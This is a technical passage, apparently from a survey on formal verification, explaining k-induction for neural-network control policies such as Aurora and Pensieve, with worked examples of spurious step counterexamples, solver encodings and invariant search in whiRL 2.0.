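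Aurora's property for excellent conditions meets all three conditions, but its property for heavy loss does not, because the sending ratio has no upper limit. The two-observation policy shows why an upper limit matters. Suppose d = 0.3 and the observations can be any nonnegative numbers. They cannot drop by 0.3 forever without falling below 0, so a good state always comes eventually. Yet a run that starts at 0.3k can have k bad states in a row, so the query is SAT for every k. A proof could instead use a ranking function, which falls by at least a fixed amount at every bad step and cannot go below some floor. The latest observation is such a function here. Alternatively, capping the observations restores the guarantee, but only for the capped system.

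Missing end points cause the same problem. For example, the network N(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x) doubles its input up to a maximum of 1. If its output becomes the next state and states above ½ are good, the system reaches a good state from any x greater than 0, but a start at 1/2ᵏ first goes through k bad states. The property is therefore true when 0 is excluded from the states, but no k proves it. Including 0 makes the property false, because 0 leads to itself.

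When only some states are initial, the infinite bad run in the proof may be one that the system never enters. The query can then be SAT for every k even though the property is true.

Even where the argument applies, it gives no estimate of k, which may be far too large to compute. It also doesn't help with false properties, for which the plain query is SAT for every k. Claessen and Sörensson therefore recommend running a separate search for counterexamples alongside their algorithm, and whiRL 2.0 alternates its query with bounded model checking for the same reason. If a property is false but every violation is free of loops, neither search gives an answer.

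## Building and solving the step query for a neural policy

whiRL 2.0 sends its queries to the same solver as whiRL 1.0, Marabou. In this section k is the number of network copies, as in whiRL 2.0.

The query has four parts:

- k copies of the policy, side by side as one large network, all with the same weights;
- a range for every input of every copy;
- constraints that tie each copy's inputs to those of the copy before it, and possibly to its output;
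- the negated property, mostly as conditions on the outputs.

Eliyahu and colleagues note that almost all solvers for neural networks accept only linear or piecewise-linear constraints, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". For these solvers, a model of the environment can include a rule such as "the next input rises by at most ½ if the output was positive", but not one that multiplies two unknown quantities.

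Aurora's liveness properties fit this form well. The liveness query requires all k states to be bad, so the conditions on the measurements become input ranges, and each copy of the network adds one inequality on its output.

A safety step is more awkward because it assumes that the earlier states are *good*. Aurora's bad state under heavy loss is defined by up to 51 inequalities that must all hold: 40 for the two ends of the latency ranges, 10 for the sending ratios and one for the output. A state is good if any one of them fails, so each assumed good state adds up to 51 alternatives for the solver to consider. One can avoid this by requiring the measurements to stay in range throughout and assuming only that the earlier outputs were good, but the proof then covers only stretches in which the measurements do stay in range.

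### A transition relation for any starting point

In a bounded check, the transition relation T matters only for states the system can reach in its first k steps. An inductive step can start from any state, so T must include every real transition from every state the system could ever reach, or the proof is unsound. Amir and colleagues identify encoding transitions from non-initial states as a requirement that k-induction adds to the earlier method.

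One of the scripts that Yang and colleagues write for their tool Reinfier fixes the first state to all zeros or all ones, then loops over the k − 1 transitions and limits how far each input can move, depending on the sign of the previous output. Deleting the line that fixes the first state gives a starting point for an induction query, but the remaining lines must then describe the environment correctly from every possible first state.

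The video policy Pensieve shows how much work this can be. A bounded check starts with one chunk downloaded, so every older entry in the history is 0, and the transitions fill in the history step by step. An inductive step may start mid-video with a full history, and no constraint yet makes that history consistent. Pensieve's inputs include both the download time and the throughput of each past chunk. Their product must equal the chunk's size, and this constraint is not linear. Without it, the solver can start from a history in which a 10-megabit chunk took one second at 1 megabit per second. Eliyahu and colleagues ran into the same dependency in their bounded checks and got around it by posing queries that fixed one of the two quantities.

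Aurora is easier in this respect because every state counts as initial, so bounded checks already start from arbitrary histories and induction doesn't enlarge the set of starting points. The histories can still be unrealistic, since the ranges allow, for example, ten falling latency gradients beside ten rising latency ratios, which a real link would hardly produce.

### Ten observations at a time

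Aurora's transition relation is mostly a set of equalities. If the first state holds observations 1 to 10, the second holds observations 2 to 11, the third holds 3 to 12, and so on. Each observation consists of three numbers, so k states contain 30 + 3(k − 1) different numbers instead of 30k. The rest are copies. Amir and colleagues build this overlap into their queries, and the saving grows with k:

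| k | ReLU neurons | Inputs, counted separately for each copy | Distinct inputs | Distinct inputs when every sending ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 96 | 60 | 33 | 22 |
| 5 | 240 | 150 | 42 | 28 |
| 10 | 480 | 300 | 57 | 38 |

The last column applies to excellent conditions, where the sending ratio is constant and only the two latency figures vary. whiRL 2.0's two Aurora proofs use depths k = 2 and k = 5.

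The equalities are also essential to the induction. If the copies had separate inputs, the solver could reuse a single bad state k times, and the query would be SAT at every k if any bad state existed. Because the inputs overlap, the solver must find one sequence of k + 9 observations in which every window of ten gives a bad output.

In the loop search that whiRL 1.0 used for liveness, a loop of five states has only 15 distinct free inputs because the same five observations repeat. The induction query with five copies has 42, so it covers many more sequences, including all those that never repeat.

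### Whether the action affects the next observation

The published description of Aurora is unclear about whether the policy's output appears in T, as one would expect for a controller that acts on its environment. Eliyahu and colleagues first say that one state can follow another if and only if its history is the earlier one shifted by a step. They then add that the network's output determines the sending rate stored in the newest entry. But none of the three statistics they list as inputs is a sending rate. The nearest is the sending ratio, which depends on the number of packets delivered as well as the number sent. The code and experiments behind the later paper are public, as *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), and can be checked to see which constraint the Aurora queries contain.

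If the step query lets the newest observation take any value in its range, the policy's actions have no effect on that observation. This over-approximation is sound, and the resulting proof holds however the network responds, including when other senders join or leave. However, the proof makes no use of feedback, so it only establishes a property of the function the policy computes on overlapping windows. That property would hold even if the policy's output were not connected to anything.

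When the observation is free, a SAT answer is weaker evidence, because the chain it returns may be impossible in the real system. If a sender on a link of fixed capacity is losing more than half its packets and raises its rate, the sending ratio should go up, but the solver may let it fall from 3 to 2. Adding a constraint that the ratio never falls after an output of 0 or more would remove some chains and might allow a proof at a smaller k, but the proof would no longer cover links where capacity frees up because another sender stops.

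The choice probably matters little for excellent conditions, where a bad state is one in which the policy holds or cuts its sending rate. A link with no loss and no queue will normally stay that way when a sender slows down, so most of the chains possible with a free observation would also be possible with real feedback.

Pensieve's transition relation does include the action, since the last chosen resolution and the last chunk size in the new state must match the policy's output in the old one. So does the transition relation for Eliyahu and colleagues' toy network, which requires inputs to rise after a positive output. Such rules make the query harder because each adds a case distinction on an output's sign or on which output is largest, and because errors in the bounds for one copy of the network carry over to the next.

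### Bound tightening

*Bound tightening* often lets a solver rule out one of a ReLU neuron's two cases before trying them. The solver uses the known range of every input to compute the range of each neuron's weighted sum. If that range lies entirely on one side of zero, the solver fixes the neuron as active or inactive, which makes it linear. The solver can also work backward from constraints on the output to narrow the input ranges. whiRL 2.0 relies on bound tightening to keep the k-step queries manageable.

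The two-observation policy from the previous section shows how the sliding window helps. Its output is d − ReLU(a − b), a bad state has an output of at most 0, and all observations lie between 0 and 1. Take d = 0.3 and k = 4, with observations o₁ to o₅:

1. The first state is bad, so the ReLU must be at least 0.3. It is therefore active, and o₁ − o₂ ≥ 0.3.
2. Since o₁ is at most 1, o₂ is at most 0.7.
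3. The second state begins with o₂, and the same reasoning gives o₃ ≤ 0.4. The third state gives o₄ ≤ 0.1.
4. The fourth state needs o₄ − o₅ ≥ 0.3, but o₄ − o₅ is at most 0.1. The query is UNSAT.

The four ReLUs allow 16 combinations of active and inactive states, but the solver has not had to try any of them because each copy of the network passed a tighter bound to the next through the observation they share.

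The effect of this on a trained network depends on the width of the input ranges. Under excellent conditions, each latency gradient can vary by 0.02 and each latency ratio by 0.01, and the sending ratios are fixed. If all the weights into a neuron had size 1, its weighted sum could vary by only 10 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.3. Any neuron whose sum at the middle of the ranges is more than 0.15 away from zero would then be settled before the search begins. All k copies have the same weights and input ranges, so a neuron settled this way in one copy is settled in all of them.

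Under heavy packet loss, the sending ratios have no upper limit. A neuron with a positive weight on one ratio and a negative weight on another can then take any value, so the input ranges alone cannot determine whether it is active.

The bounded checks with whiRL 1.0 fit this explanation. On a single thread, the tool took seconds to check ten copies of Aurora against the requirement to eventually change the rate under excellent conditions, but it timed out on nine copies under heavy loss. The ranges may not be the only reason, since a bad state in the first case also needs an output of exactly 0, a much tighter condition than "at least 0". The number of neurons alone does not predict solving time well.

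The solver has to branch on the neurons that remain undecided, and each additional copy of Aurora can add as many as 48 of them. Solving time can therefore grow exponentially with k, even though the query grows only linearly.

### The alternating loop

Amir and colleagues run bounded model checking and k-induction in turn at each k, in what their conference slides call a portfolio approach. The loop starts at k = 1 and has three exits:

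- *Refuted.* The bounded check returns SAT, and the tool reports the violation.
- *Proved.* The induction query returns UNSAT.
- *Timeout.* The time limit runs out. The bounded checks that did finish still show that there is no violation up to their depth.

If neither query settles the question, the tool raises k by 1 and tries again.

In a system like Aurora, where every state is initial, the two liveness queries overlap. The loop search is the induction query plus the condition that the last state equals an earlier one. If the induction query is UNSAT, the loop search must be too, so a tool that ran the induction query first could skip the loop search in the final round. There are also reasons to run the loop search first. It has fewer free variables, so it is likely to finish sooner, and if the property is false, it can find a counterexample that makes the harder induction query unnecessary.

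The loop as described starts each query from scratch, although the query for k + 1 contains the one for k. The sliding window would allow the kind of reuse between depths that Een and Sörensson used for circuits. For example, if a solver has shown that neuron 7 cannot be active in the first of two consecutive bad states, the same holds for every consecutive pair in a longer chain.

### Leaving inputs unconstrained

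Some inputs are hard to model, and others may not matter for the property. whiRL 2.0 allows *input abstraction*, where the user drops the constraints on chosen input fields. The solver can then give those fields any value, including values and combinations that the environment never produces.

As with any over-approximation, an UNSAT answer also holds for the real system, but a SAT answer may not. A proof therefore covers more conditions than the user specified. After a SAT answer, the user has to check whether the example can occur in the real system or put some constraints back.

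Fixing a field has the opposite effect from freeing it. When Eliyahu and colleagues fixed one of Pensieve's two dependent inputs, a violation they found could be real, but finding none did not rule out violations at other values of that input. Freeing the input would have kept an UNSAT answer valid for all its values, but would also have produced more spurious violations.

That price may be a larger k or no proof at all. Give the two-observation policy a third input z, so that its output is

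0.6 − 0.5z − ReLU(a − b),

and suppose that z is never above 0.1 in the real system. A bad state then needs a drop of at least 0.55 between a and b. Two such drops in a row don't fit between 1 and 0, so the query is UNSAT at k = 2. If the user abstracts z and lets it range from 0 to 1, a drop of 0.1 can be enough. Ten bad states in a row become possible, and the proof needs k = 11. With a coefficient of 0.6 instead of 0.5, setting z to 1 makes every state bad, and the abstracted query is SAT at every k even though the real property is true.

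### Solvers since 2021

Marabou has changed considerably since the whiRL papers, and *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the current architecture. Marabou now supports tanh, which it did not when the Aurora experiments were designed, and that limit shaped them. *NN4SysBench* (Lin, He and colleagues), a benchmark collection for networks used in computer systems, kept tanh in its Aurora-style controllers, and Marabou checked one or two copies of them in 0.02 to 0.23 seconds on average.

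The same benchmark includes multi-step queries called "chain models", in which each copy's output becomes part of the next copy's input, so the action does affect what follows. The chains have 151 inputs, which fits five steps of 30 inputs plus one extra value. The controllers have about 600, 1,500 and 4,100 trained parameters. Marabou could not run the chains because they contain operations it did not support.

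α,β-CROWN, a solver that runs on graphics processors, took between 2.2 and 4.0 seconds on average. It also took about 2.2 seconds on some single copies of the smallest controller, so much of that time is probably start-up. These are bounded checks with randomly generated specifications, which Lin and colleagues adapted so that existing solvers could handle them. They don't show that an inductive step over wide input ranges would be as quick.

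α,β-CROWN computes linear upper and lower bounds for a whole network at once. Where the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the problem into smaller parts and bounds each of them again. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these parts simultaneously. The solver accepts any function built from supported operations, so a user can combine a policy, a model of its environment and a property in one expression, and it checks whether that expression is positive for every input in a box.

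A liveness query with free observations can be put in exactly that form. Take the requirement that Aurora eventually raises its rate, with oᵢ as the i-th observation and N as the policy. No k bad states occur in a row if and only if

max( N(o₁, …, o₁₀), N(o₂, …, o₁₁), …, N(oₖ, …, oₖ₊₉) ) > 0

for all observations in the box. The maximum is piecewise linear, and the sliding window needs no constraints of its own because the copies simply read the same variables. Under heavy loss, the user would first have to cap the sending ratio, since a box needs finite sides.

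The number of distinct inputs matters if the solver splits the input ranges. Halving each of the 22 free inputs at k = 2 under excellent conditions gives about 4 million boxes, which a graphics processor can process in a few hundred batches. Without the shared window there would be 40 inputs and about a trillion boxes. At k = 5 under heavy loss there are 42 inputs and more than 4 trillion boxes. Splitting every input is then impractical, so the solver has to split on undecided neurons or settle most boxes early. A user can also divide the state space by hand and solve the pieces separately, as in the later work on spacecraft docking.

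Judging by these figures, a single machine can now handle five copies of a controller with a few thousand parameters when the specification is favourable. The benchmark for k-induction itself is still whiRL 2.0's proof at k = 5, which involved 240 ReLUs.

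## Why the inductive step fails when the property may be true

When the inductive step is SAT, the solver returns a *step counterexample*, a sequence of k good states followed by a bad one. The counterexample is *spurious* if the real system never produces that sequence.

If T is exact and the property is true, every step counterexample begins in a state that no run reaches. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for k = 1, and the same argument works for any k. If a run reached the first state, it could continue along the sequence to the bad state, so the property would be false. Knowing that the first state is unreachable does not show whether a larger k will help, because increasing k removes some unreachable starting states but never removes others. If T is too loose, the model may also reach a starting state that the real system never reaches.

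### A larger k would be enough

*Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) has an example with three variables x, y and z, which start at 0, 1 and 2. At each step the values rotate, so x takes the value of y, y takes that of z, and z takes that of x. The property is x ≠ y, which is true because the three values always differ.

With k = 1, the solver can start from (0, 1, 1), which is good, and move to (1, 1, 0), which is bad. With k = 2, it can go through two good states, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and reach the bad state (0, 0, 1). With k = 3, no such sequence exists. Three good states in a row require x ≠ y, y ≠ z and z ≠ x in terms of the original values, which rules out every start in which two values are equal. The fourth state is good if x ≠ y, which the first state already guarantees.

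### No k is enough

Now take a policy that observes a number x and outputs ReLU(x), in an environment that adds the output to the state:

x′ = x + ReLU(x).

Runs start anywhere from −1 to 0, and the property is x ≤ 1. ReLU outputs 0 for all of these starting values, so x never changes and the property is true.

Above 0, however, the state doubles at each step. For any k, a path starting at 1.5·2⁻ᵏ has k good states, the last of which is 0.75, followed by the bad state 1.5. At k = 3, for example, the path is 0.1875, 0.375, 0.75, 1.5. The step query is therefore SAT for every k.

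The simple-path constraint does not exclude these sequences, because their states are all different. It only removes failures that depend on a loop of good states, as in the four-state example from de Moura and colleagues and a circuit in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026).

For the doubling system, adding x ≤ 0 to the property makes the inductive step succeed at k = 1, because any state that meets this condition is its own successor. The added bound has to be exact. With x ≤ c for any c between 0 and 1, the solver can start at 1.5c·2⁻ᵏ and break the bound after k good states. Even x ≤ 0.001 fails at every k, although no run goes above 0. The states that lead to a violation lie arbitrarily close to 0, which is an initial state.

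### The model allows moves that the environment never makes

In the examples so far, T was exact. Suppose now that a policy pushes the state halfway back to 0 at each step and an outside disturbance u is added:

x′ = x/2 + u.

Runs start at 0, and the property is that x stays between −1 and 1. If the real disturbance is never larger than 0.4 in either direction, x never goes beyond ±0.8 and the property is true. Suppose the engineer doesn't know this limit and allows disturbances of up to 0.6. The solver can then find a run that goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, which violates the property.

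This sequence starts from an initial state, so the bounded check finds it too. Only a tighter T can help, because the property is false in the model and neither a larger k nor a strengthening changes that. T need not be exact. With a limit of 0.5, the step already succeeds at k = 1, since a state between −1 and 1 moves to at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

One reason a model may be looser than intended is that the solver cannot accept the exact dynamics as input. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, studied controllers that steer an object through a plane. They found that the network verifiers then available could not take a rule such as x′ = x + 0.1a, which combines the policy's input x and its output a. Encoding the environment as part of the network also failed, because the verifiers did not support the necessary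 operations and because a network computes one output per input, while a noisy environment can respond in many ways. α,β-CROWN now accepts many rules that combine inputs and outputs, but a user whose solver does not may have to loosen or drop the link between the action and the next state.

### The observation leaves out part of the true state

Suppose a craft starts at position 0 and moves 0.4 in its first step, and drag then halves its speed at each step. The policy takes only the position as input and outputs a thrust of ReLU(position − 1), so the engine stays off up to position 1. The craft passes through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 and stays below 0.8, so the property that its position never exceeds 1 is true.

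If the state is only the position, it doesn't determine the speed. Unless the engineer already knows which speeds go with which positions, T has to allow any move of up to 0.4 from any position. The solver then finds the history 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, in which the craft never slows down. Each move has a length that can occur in a real run, but no real run contains all three moves.

The remedy here is to add the missing information to the state. If the state holds the last two positions, p and then q, the next position is exactly q + (q − p)/2, and the bounded check no longer finds a violation. The inductive step still fails at k = 1, because the solver can start with the craft at 0.9 and then 1, which leads to 1.05. It also fails at every larger k, because the craft can approach 1 in ever smaller moves and then pass it. However, the property can now be strengthened to make the step succeed at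 k = 1. The craft will coast to a stop at 2q − p, which is the same at every step, so it is enough to add the conditions p ≤ q and 2q − p ≤ 0.8.

Grouping states together has the same effect. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried to show that a learned controller always brings one spacecraft to another. In one attempt, they divided positions and velocities into cells and allowed a move between two cells if any state in the first could reach the second. In one resulting path, the craft heads towards its target for three cells, then enters a cell where it moves away, and finally drifts off. They judged such paths spurious. Dividing the cells further did not remove the cycles, and every cell still had a path out of the region they were studying, so they abandoned the method.

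Aurora's model has the same gap, because its transition relation does not require the whole history to be consistent with a single link capacity and set of other senders.

### The property is false

If runs of the earlier system x′ = x + ReLU(x) can start anywhere from −1 to 0.01 instead of 0, the property x ≤ 1 becomes false, because the run that starts at 0.01 doubles at each step and its eighth state is 1.28. The step query does not change. Up to k = 7, the base case is UNSAT and the step is SAT, just as they are for the true property. The results first differ at k = 8, where the base case for the false property becomes SAT.

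When every state is initial, as with Aurora, no counterexample can start from an unreachable state, so a step counterexample to a safety property is a violation in the model. The remaining task is to find out whether T, the observation or the policy causes it. For liveness, a SAT answer may still mean only that k is too small, as in the two-observation example.

### Why learned policies are exposed

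Ordinary programs have the same problem. *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015) gives the example of a loop counter that only takes positive values, but the inductive step must also cover negative ones. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool for checking software, calls loop invariants the key bottleneck for k-induction on programs with complex loops.

The inductive step will probably fail more often with a learned policy. Training adjusts the network only on the states it visits, but the step query covers every state that satisfies the property, including states far from any that training visited. The reward does not determine what the network does in those states.

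The doubling example shows how this can happen. Let the policy output w·ReLU(x), where w is a trainable weight, and suppose that training only visits states from −1 to 0. The neuron outputs 0 on all of them, so w doesn't affect the reward, its gradient is 0, and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. If w is 0 or negative, a state between 0 and 1 cannot rise, and the step succeeds at k = 1. If w is positive, a state above 0 grows by a factor of 1 + w, and the step fails at every k. The two policies act identically in every run and earn the same reward, and with the usual symmetric random start, training is equally likely to produce either one.

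This is a theoretical argument, and real training is less extreme. Exploration pushes the system into states that the final policy would avoid, and many training set-ups start from a wide range of states. In addition, many of a network's neurons are active on some visited states, and their weights determine much of its behaviour on unvisited ones.

Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until each earned about the same reward as the original. They then looked for inputs with heavy packet loss on which a copy fails to slow down. Some copies failed only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended on the absolute size of the ratios. They conclude that policies with the same reward on the training set can generalise very differently outside it, but they did not check whether such differences change the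 outcome of an inductive step.

### What has been measured

No published work appears to measure how often the step failures of learned policies are spurious. Amir and colleagues report the k at which each proof succeeded but do not analyse the SAT answers at smaller k. Mandal and colleagues found counterexamples for their first docking controller in many regions at every k they tried, but they show only one of these trajectories, in which the craft really does take a long detour.

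The closest thing to a count of such failures comes from Zhou and Tripakis, who trained 18 controllers to steer an object towards a goal. The controllers came in nine sizes, from 2 × 32 to 2 × 1,024 neurons, each trained in an environment with noise and in one without. The object had to stay within 0.22 ≤ x ≤ 0.98 and 0.54 ≤ y ≤ 0.98. For every controller, they checked whether a single step could leave the same slightly smaller box, 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95 and 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. This was possible for only one of the 18, the 2 × 128 controller in the environment without noise.

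This success rate is higher than one might expect from the argument about unvisited states. But the state has only two numbers, so training may well have covered most of the box, whereas Aurora's input has 30. The result also depends on how well the researchers chose the box. The 2 × 128 controller may still be safe even though the inductive step fails for it. Some states in the box lead out of it, but Zhou and Tripakis do not establish whether a run from the starting area ever reaches them, or whether the object then leaves the larger safe region.

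A proper count would be hard to produce because deciding whether the first state of a sequence is reachable is itself a safety problem. It would be feasible for small systems where a tool can compute the reachable states exactly, but those are the least like Aurora.

### A diagnostic routine

An engineer with a step counterexample has to choose what to change. The following checks narrow down the cause. They assume that the bounded check at the same k has already returned UNSAT, since they would be unnecessary if it had found a genuine violation.

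1. **Replay the sequence in a simulator.** Set the simulator to the first state, give it the disturbances that appear in the sequence, and compare each next state with the solver's. If a transition does not replay, T is too loose at that point. When the state is only an observation, the simulator also needs values for the hidden quantities, such as the capacity of the link. If one set of values reproduces the whole sequence, the history is possible. If a search finds none, it is probably impossible, though a search by simulation cannot prove that.

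2. **Test whether the first state is reachable.** This takes a bounded query that starts from the initial states and looks for a run into a small box around the first state. A box is better than the exact point, because a run will rarely hit a given real number exactly. If the query is SAT, replay from the state it reached, since that state may not lead to a violation even though its neighbour does.

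3. **Look for a predecessor.** One further copy of the policy is enough to check whether some good state leads to the first one. If none does, this particular counterexample disappears at k + 1, although the solver may find another.

4. **Test whether the sequence closes into a loop.** If the good states in a safety query repeat, the simple-path constraint may be enough. If the bad states in a liveness query can form a loop and a run can reach it, the property is false in the model. For a sliding window, the constant-history test from the liveness section is a cheap first attempt.

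The second check can also find a violation earlier than bounded model checking alone. *Beyond k-induction* (2019) criticises the standard algorithm for treating every step counterexample as spurious, even when it is the end of a real violation. In the doubling system with starts up to 0.01, the solver at k = 4 can return a step counterexample that begins anywhere above 1/16 and up to 1/8, such as at 0.08. A query with four states then finds the run 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, and joining this run to the counterexample gives the violation at the eighth state. A bounded check would have needed eight states in one query. This depends on the solver returning a counterexample that begins close to a state a run can reach, so it will not always work.

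An UNSAT result from the second check covers only the number of steps in the query. *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]* (2021) therefore also tries to prove by k-induction that the system never enters the first state. If the base case and inductive step queries are both UNSAT, the counterexample is spurious. If only the inductive step fails, the counterexample may or may not be spurious.

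That proof can fail for the same reason as the original one. In the doubling system with initial states from −1 to 0, suppose the counterexample starts at 0.75. No run reaches 0.75, but k-induction cannot prove this for any k, because the solver can choose a path to it from 0.375, 0.1875 and so on. Excluding 0.75 alone would not help much, since the solver could start at 0.76 instead.

Comparing the counterexamples at several values of k is often more informative than studying one of them. If the starts at k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.75, 0.375 and 0.1875, they are closing in on 0, and raising k further is unlikely to work. The results then point to the next step:

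| What the checks find | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A transition does not replay | T is too loose | Tighten the model of the environment |
| Each transition replays, but no single set of hidden values explains them all | The observation omits something | Add it to the state, or constrain the history |
| A run reaches the first state and the violation replays | The property is false | Retrain the policy, or weaken the property |
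| The first state has no good predecessor | k is too small | Raise k |
| The good states repeat | A loop that no run reaches | Forbid repeated states, or strengthen the property |
| The first state moves closer to the reachable states as k grows | No k is enough | Strengthen the property |

A tighter model makes the proof cover fewer environments, so the added constraint needs justification. Even if the sequence does not replay on one simulated link, it may be possible on another.

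Retraining can also help when the property is true. In the example with the weight w, training from some starting states between 0 and 1, with a penalty for rising above 1, would give w a gradient and push it towards 0 or below. The inductive step would then succeed, and the policy's behaviour in its normal runs would not change. The new network still needs its own proof, because retraining can also change what it does in states where the old one was fine.

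## Strengthening the property with extra invariants

Strengthening adds a condition J to the property P to exclude the starting states that make the inductive step fail. In the doubling system x′ = x + ReLU(x), J was x ≤ 0. J is easy to spot there because the system has only one variable and one neuron, but finding J for Aurora, which has 30 inputs and 48 neurons, requires a tool.

### What the added condition must do

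J proves a safety property on its own if it meets three requirements:

- Every initial state meets J.
- No bad state meets J.
- Every transition preserves J, so a state that meets J never has a successor that breaks it.

Every run then starts inside J and cannot leave it. Each requirement takes one solver query to check, and the last usually needs only one copy of the policy.

A weaker J can still help. If J meets the first and third requirements, it holds in every state of every run, so the inductive step for P can assume J in all k + 1 states, including the last.

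Sometimes an invariant J is preserved only where P holds. Suppose a system replaces two numbers x and y by their average at every step, and both start between 0 and 1. Let P be x ≤ 1 and J be y ≤ 1. From x = 1 and y = 5, both numbers become 3, so P alone is not inductive. Swapping the two values shows that J alone is not inductive either. P and J together are inductive, because the average of two numbers that are at most 1 is at most 1. In such cases, the induction step has to assume both P and J and prove both.

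Amir and colleagues describe an invariant as a split of the state space into two parts, S₁ and S₂, with no transition from S₁ to S₂. The split is useful if S₁ contains all the initial states and S₂ all the bad ones. Citing a 2016 result by Padon and colleagues, they note that finding such a split is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every system. If the property is true, the set of all reachable states always works as S₁, but it may have no description that a solver can use. Checking a proposed invariant J is much easier than finding one.

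### A binary search for the tipping point

whiRL 2.0 contains a semi-automatic invariant finder. The user supplies a condition on the output, such as "the sending rate goes down", and marks the variables whose bounds the tool may move. The tool then tightens or loosens one bound by binary search and calls the solver at each step, until it has located the point where the answer flips from SAT to UNSAT. It can either keep the output condition fixed and move the input ranges, or keep the inputs fixed and move a bound on the output.

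Binary search works here because raising L removes inputs from the range between L and U and adds none, so once the query for a bad input in that range is UNSAT, it stays UNSAT. Each query at the midpoint therefore halves the remaining candidates for L. Binary search would not work for a range that slides without shrinking, because the answer to "is there a bad input between c and c + 1?" can switch back and forth many times as c grows.

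Yang and colleagues rely on the same fact for the "breakpoint" search in their tool Reinfier. They prove that a property stays true if one narrows its precondition or widens the set of allowed outputs. When the solver returns a counterexample, the search saves some queries by jumping to the value in that counterexample instead of stopping at the midpoint. For example, if the solver checks whether the output can be −2 or less and finds an input with output −7, this also answers the query for −7. With several parameters, Reinfier uses binary search only for the last and steps through the others at the chosen precision, so two outer parameters with 100 steps each would take 10,000 binary searches.

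### Two bounds for Aurora

Aurora should not slow down on an excellent link, but it sometimes does. whiRL 2.0's Algorithm 1 measures how sharply. The user chooses a precision η and a value ε, which takes the place of 0.01 in the latency ranges for excellent conditions. The algorithm keeps track of two output levels, one that the network can reach, which starts at 0, and one that it cannot, which starts at −M for some large M. It then repeats the following:

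1. Take the midpoint b of the two levels.
2. Query whether any allowed input gives an output of b or less.
3. If the answer is SAT, b becomes the new reachable level. If it is UNSAT, b becomes the new unreachable level.

The loop stops when the levels are less than η apart and returns the unreachable level. With M = 100 and η = 0.01, it takes 14 queries. Amir and colleagues report that the search ends within a few seconds, but they do not give the bound it found. If the bound were −2, Aurora would never cut its rate by 4.8 per cent or more in one step on an excellent link, because an output of −2 divides the rate by 1.05.

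Algorithm 2 deals with heavy loss. The latency ranges stay the same, and the user chooses P, the highest sending ratio to consider. The query looks for an input on which the sender fails to slow down (an output of 0 or more) while all ten sending ratios lie between L and P. The binary search varies L and stops once its two ends are within 1 of each other. For example, if P = 9 and the solver returns UNSAT at L = 5, SAT at 3 and UNSAT at 4, the algorithm returns 4, so the sender always slows down when all ten sending ratios are between 4 and 9. A width of 1 is fairly coarse, since a sending ratio of 3 means that two thirds of the packets go unacknowledged and a ratio of 4 means three quarters.

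Both algorithms, as printed, assume that the UNSAT end of their starting range is UNSAT. Algorithm 2 starts with L = P and never checks whether the sender slows down when all ten ratios equal P. If the sender doesn't slow down, every query in the loop returns SAT, and the algorithm still returns P as though it were a proven bound. With P = 2, the smallest value the algorithm accepts, the loop never runs and the algorithm returns 2 regardless of the network. Algorithm 1 has the same problem at −M. One extra query at the unchecked end of the range would fix each algorithm.

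Amir and colleagues used bounds like these to find that equally rewarded copies of Aurora fail in different ways. For a copy that fails only when one sending ratio is at least twice another, Algorithm 2 would find a different L for every P, at about half of P or below. The copies that depended on the absolute size of the ratios had a fixed threshold M. They always slowed down when all ratios were between 1 and M, but not when the range extended slightly beyond M.

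The fixed threshold is odd. The range from 1 to M includes a history in which every sending ratio is 1, so nothing is lost. If the latencies are in the same narrow ranges as in Algorithm 2, such a copy slows down on a perfect link and may fail to slow down when losses are at their worst. A few one-copy queries reveal this behavior, which is not visible in the reward.

### Whether these bounds are invariants

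Amir and colleagues call the two results Invariant A and Invariant B. Both algorithms query a single copy of the network, and neither query contains the transition relation T. The results are therefore facts about the function the network computes, such as that the output is above b whenever the inputs lie in a certain region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses the term "step-wise" for this kind of check, which covers one decision but not what happens next.

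Such a fact is trivially an invariant. It holds in every state, reachable or not, so it is true initially and every transition preserves it. Adding it does not strengthen the property because it excludes no states.

The region is not an invariant either. Even if all ten sending ratios are between 4 and 9 now, the next one can be 2. No useful invariant can exist in this model of Aurora because every state is initial. An invariant therefore has to contain every state, which leaves S₂ empty in the split into S₁ and S₂.

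### Using one-copy facts as lemmas

Adding a fact about one copy of the network to a query that already contains that copy can be useful, even though the solver could derive the fact itself.

If the network's output becomes part of the next state, a bound on the output also bounds that part of the state. In the one-neuron example, where the next state is the output, the property became provable at k = 1 once it included x ≥ 2. An output search like Algorithm 1, run on the states from 0 to 10, would find almost the same bound, about 1.99, automatically. This slightly looser bound still works, because every state from 1.99 to 10 goes to 2.

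A lemma can also replace copies of the network. For example, unrolling would take ten copies to bound how far Aurora's sending rate can fall during ten steps on an excellent link. If Algorithm 1 has returned −2, each step divides the rate by less than 1.05, so ten steps divide it by less than 1.63, and no further query is needed. The true factor may be much smaller, because the lemma allows the worst output at every step, which the overlap between the ten histories may rule out.

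Finally, a lemma can shorten the search. The liveness query for heavy loss looks for k bad states in a row. For a copy of Aurora that fails only when one sending ratio is at least twice another, every bad window must contain such a pair. Adding this constraint to the query rules out many windows before the solver processes any neuron. It also shows that a constant history is never bad for this copy, so the simplest kind of liveness violation cannot occur. But "some ratio is at least twice some other" has 90 cases for a window of ten, and checking them may take as long as the time saved on the neurons.

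### Methods that do compute preserved sets

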